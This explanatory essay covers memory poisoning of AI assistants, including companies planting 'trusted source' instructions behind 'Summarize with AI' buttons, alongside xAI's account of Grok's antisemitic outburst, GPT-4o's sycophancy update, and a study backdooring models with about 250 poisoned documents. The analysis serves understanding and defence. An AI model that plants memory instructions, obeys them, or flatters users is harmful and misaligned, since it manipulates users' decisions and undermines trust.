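An injected instruction normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, unless the system has saved a copy. Many systems now save a lot of text. An assistant may keep notes about its user or look up what strangers have posted, and its developer may train the next model on users' ratings and web pages. A sentence stored in any of these ways can affect conversations weeks later, sometimes with people who don't know its author.

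### Notes about the user

Memory features save facts and preferences, such as a liking for short answers, and copy them into the context of later conversations. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, describes the store as a database specific to each user. Users add to it by talking to the assistant ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), so an outsider who injects an instruction can add to it too. The entry is part of MITRE's broader category *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers text that the model rereads at every turn of one long thread.

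A stored memory changes only the model's context, although MITRE describes it as persisting "changes to the LLM". MITRE's catalogue classifies the Tay case as data poisoning, not context poisoning. Context poisoning would be the better label if Tay only stored users' phrases and looked them up later, as it did according to one unsourced account from 2016.

Companies already try to plant such notes. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many of the prompts were behind buttons marked "Summarize with AI". A reader who clicked one sent the assistant a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.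 The most extreme prompts tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising copy.

Microsoft counted attempts but gives no figure for how often an assistant saved the note or how often a saved note changed a later answer. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It also uses an invented example, in which a finance director commits millions to a supplier because of a forgotten click. Microsoft calls the technique "already widespread", but 31 companies are limited evidence for that, although a search of email links would miss buttons that people encountered only on websites.

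These prompts are hard to stop by ranking sources, because the click puts the company's words into the user's own message. Even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give those words the user's authority. This is still manipulation, because the user asked for a summary but never agreed to the note. The software could ask the user before it saves anything. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a similar proposal from the security company Forcepoint. In its design, the software would record where each memory came from and hold any entry that contradicts an older one until the user confirms it.

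A planted note usually affects only the person whose assistant saved it, because each user has a separate database. But if a company's agents share one set of notes, a single bad entry can affect every employee who uses those agents.

A user who knows about a planted note can easily remove it. Most assistants have a settings page where the user can view and delete saved memories, and the next conversation starts without the deleted entry. Noticing the note is harder, because a recommendation looks much the same whether the assistant compared ten products or read a planted sentence. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant for its reasons and references. That may help, though the assistant draws its explanation from the same context as the recommendation. Deleting the note also does not undo decisions the user has already made, such as signing a contract.

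The delay also makes testing harder. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated attacks against agents with memory. Some agents behaved normally for much of an interaction before going wrong. Checks that looked at one step at a time could miss attacks that changed an agent's behaviour gradually or took effect only after a trigger. A tester therefore has to follow an agent across many tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to the planted text.

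TechRadar reports that in laboratory tests, an attack called MINJA got its records into an agent's memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its aim more than 70% of the time. The three models tested were small or are now old. A January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records notes that these figures came from idealised conditions and that few people have studied realistic ones. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still described memory poisoning as a danger researchers were warning about.

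### Grok and other people's posts

An assistant can also be affected by stored text that it never saved. Websites and social networks keep what people write, and a model reads it when looking up an answer. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on X (formerly Twitter) who mention it in a post, and earlier posts in the thread can become part of its context. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic abuse for hours.

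NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes some of the posts. Grok accused the owner of an X account of celebrating the deaths of children in a Texas flood, drew attention to the account's Jewish surname, and then posted a series of stereotypes. It claimed to identify a woman in a picture, but the account appeared to have nothing to do with her. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the "problem", Grok named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, the American senators and representatives Rosen, Lankford, Goldman and colleagues (2025) complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

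Three days later, xAI apologised and gave an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's context. xAI blamed three of them in particular:

- to speak bluntly and not worry about offending the politically correct;
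- to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

With these in place, Grok prioritized matching the earlier posts in a thread over refusing an objectionable request. If the thread contained hate speech, Grok produced more of it. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, some 16 hours after the update (xAI, 2025).

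Not all of this was prompt injection as defined earlier. A user who asked Grok to recommend genocide was giving it an instruction, but a hateful post earlier in the thread might contain no instruction at all. Such posts acted more like the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, and xAI had instructed the model to imitate them. A stranger's post could therefore shape Grok's answer to somebody else. xAI described this happening within a thread and did not claim that abuse in one thread changed Grok's replies in another.

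xAI says it identified the three lines through "ablations and experiments", which presumably means removing instructions and comparing the replies. That is the right kind of test, but the company's explanation includes no results from it. There is also a complication that the explanation leaves out. NPR, writing before it appeared, reported that xAI had added a different instruction to the system prompt over the previous weekend, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July too. If both sets were in the context that day, outsiders can't tell which did more harm.

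On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to PolitiFact. On 12 July, according to Maginative (2025), he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". That seems to conflict with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Both could be partly right. The update changed only the context, but a model can produce such material so readily only if its training made that possible, and instructions then make the material more or less likely to appear. On the afternoon of the shutdown, Grok itself generated text blaming "an earlier model iteration". A chatbot's account of its own failure is also generated text, and it has no value as evidence unless the developer confirms it.

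xAI deleted the old instructions and tested the system on simulations of the threads that had triggered Grok's offensive posts. It also began removing those posts. Users' hateful posts had less effect on the model once it was no longer instructed to match their tone.

But by then Grok's outburst was news, and the reports were on the web. When people asked the company's next model, Grok 4, for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet. Its searches found the "MechaHitler" meme, xAI explained on 15 July (quoted in Willison, 2025). An old output became an input to a newer model without any training on it. Deleting the original posts could not have prevented this, because journalists and people making jokes had copied the name widely. xAI changed the prompts instead.

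### Grok compared with Tay

Many people thought of Tay at once, including Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University and spoke to NPR. The resemblance is close in some respects:

| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before shutdown | about 16 hours after launch | about 16 hours after a faulty update |
| Where it posted | publicly, on Twitter | publicly, on the same network, now called X |
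| How it produced replies | unpublished; probably by reusing lines people had written | a language model composed them token by token |
| What users did | dictated slurs and baited it | goaded it and called it into hateful threads |
| What the operator contributed | almost certainly the echo function | instructions to match the tone of posts |
| Offensive replies nobody dictated | yes | yes |
| Did users change the program? | disputed | no, according to xAI |
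| Company's explanation | an unnamed "vulnerability" | quoted lines of instruction |
| Afterwards | withdrawn for good after a brief accidental return | back within days |

The two 16-hour periods match by coincidence and measure different things. Tay was new, whereas Grok had been answering the public for a long time, and xAI could point to a change made shortly before the trouble. That makes its explanation easier to believe than any account of Tay. NPR notes that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up a supposed genocide of white South Africans.

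Hall suggested that Tay and Grok both seemed to be taking in information in real time. xAI has confirmed this for Grok, but Microsoft never confirmed it for Tay. Grok's case weakens one possible sign that Tay was learning, a rise in hostile replies to harmless messages during the day. A program with fixed weights could show the same rise if it reads other people's posts and the threads around it fill up with abuse. Testing saved copies of the bot without network access avoids this problem.

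### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

The public's reactions changed ChatGPT itself in April 2025, as many people believe happened to Tay, though the change was slower and involved no attack. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

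The stored input in this case was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' ratings. Many ratings together can favour one way of answering over another, even though a rating contains no words for the model to repeat.

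A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let M be the score that the main signals give an answer, U the score from users' ratings, and w the weight on those ratings. The total reward is

R = (1 − w)·M + w·U

Suppose a candid answer gets M = 0.8 and U = 0.6, while a flattering one gets M = 0.5 and U = 0.9.

| Weight on ratings (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
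|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

An adjustment that raises w by 0.06 does no visible harm, and a developer who tests it alone would approve it. Two such adjustments together give flattery a higher reward than the alternative, and training then pushes the model toward flattery in every conversation.

OpenAI describes something of this kind. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". In its first statement, a few days earlier, it had given a simpler and more confident explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The ratings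 therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI has not published a test that isolates their share.

OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories increased the sycophancy, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. The new version did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, which is unsurprising because the model flattered its users. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than the testers' impressions.

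The fault affected everyone who used the new version, including people who had never rated a reply. Users could not remove it by opening a new conversation or deleting a memory, because it was in θ. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The repair was quick because OpenAI still had the old weights and knew which release to reverse.

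Users gave honest opinions of single replies, and OpenAI turned them into a standard for all replies. Nobody planted anything, so this was not data poisoning. It was also not manipulation in the sense used here, which covers only changes to the context. Miller and colleagues had demanded more testing for software that learns from the public. Their argument applies better to this update than to Tay, because OpenAI itself believes that user feedback helped change the model.

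### How few documents can poison a model

Ratings reach a model only through a developer who collects them, but anyone can publish a web page that may end up in training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant even as models grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. The team was mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and the Alan Turing Institute.

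The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. The behaviour in this case was writing gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure.

To detect gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss −ln p over the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 200 means a typical token had a probability of about one in 200. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was already visibly damaged. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

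For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack required a fixed percentage of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest, which was trained on nearly 22 times as much text. A likely reason the number stayed constant is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them provides no evidence about what should follow it. The experiments do not test this explanation.

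The researchers also tested the pattern on other behaviours. A model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The Llama model still refused these requests without the trigger.

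In principle, one person can produce 250 documents, but developers select and filter what they collect, so a published page may never enter a training set. Anthropic argues that getting documents included was already the main obstacle for attackers, much more than the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

It is uncertain how much the result means for current assistants. The largest model in the main experiment had 13 billion weights, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and earlier studies disagree about this. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened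 the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

We can also infer little from the figure of 250 about how many hostile users it would take to make a chatbot generally racist. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and clean data do not counteract it, whereas all the friendly conversations in the same data would work against general hostility. MITRE's account of Tay describes a general change, so this study does not support it.

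Removing a poisoned page from the web does not change a model already trained on it. The developer has to restore older weights, retrain, or hope that further training on clean data removes the behaviour, but must first know that something is wrong. OpenAI's staff could see within two days that GPT-4o had become too flattering, because the behaviour appeared across its conversations. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model passes the usual tests and misbehaves only when somebody types the trigger.
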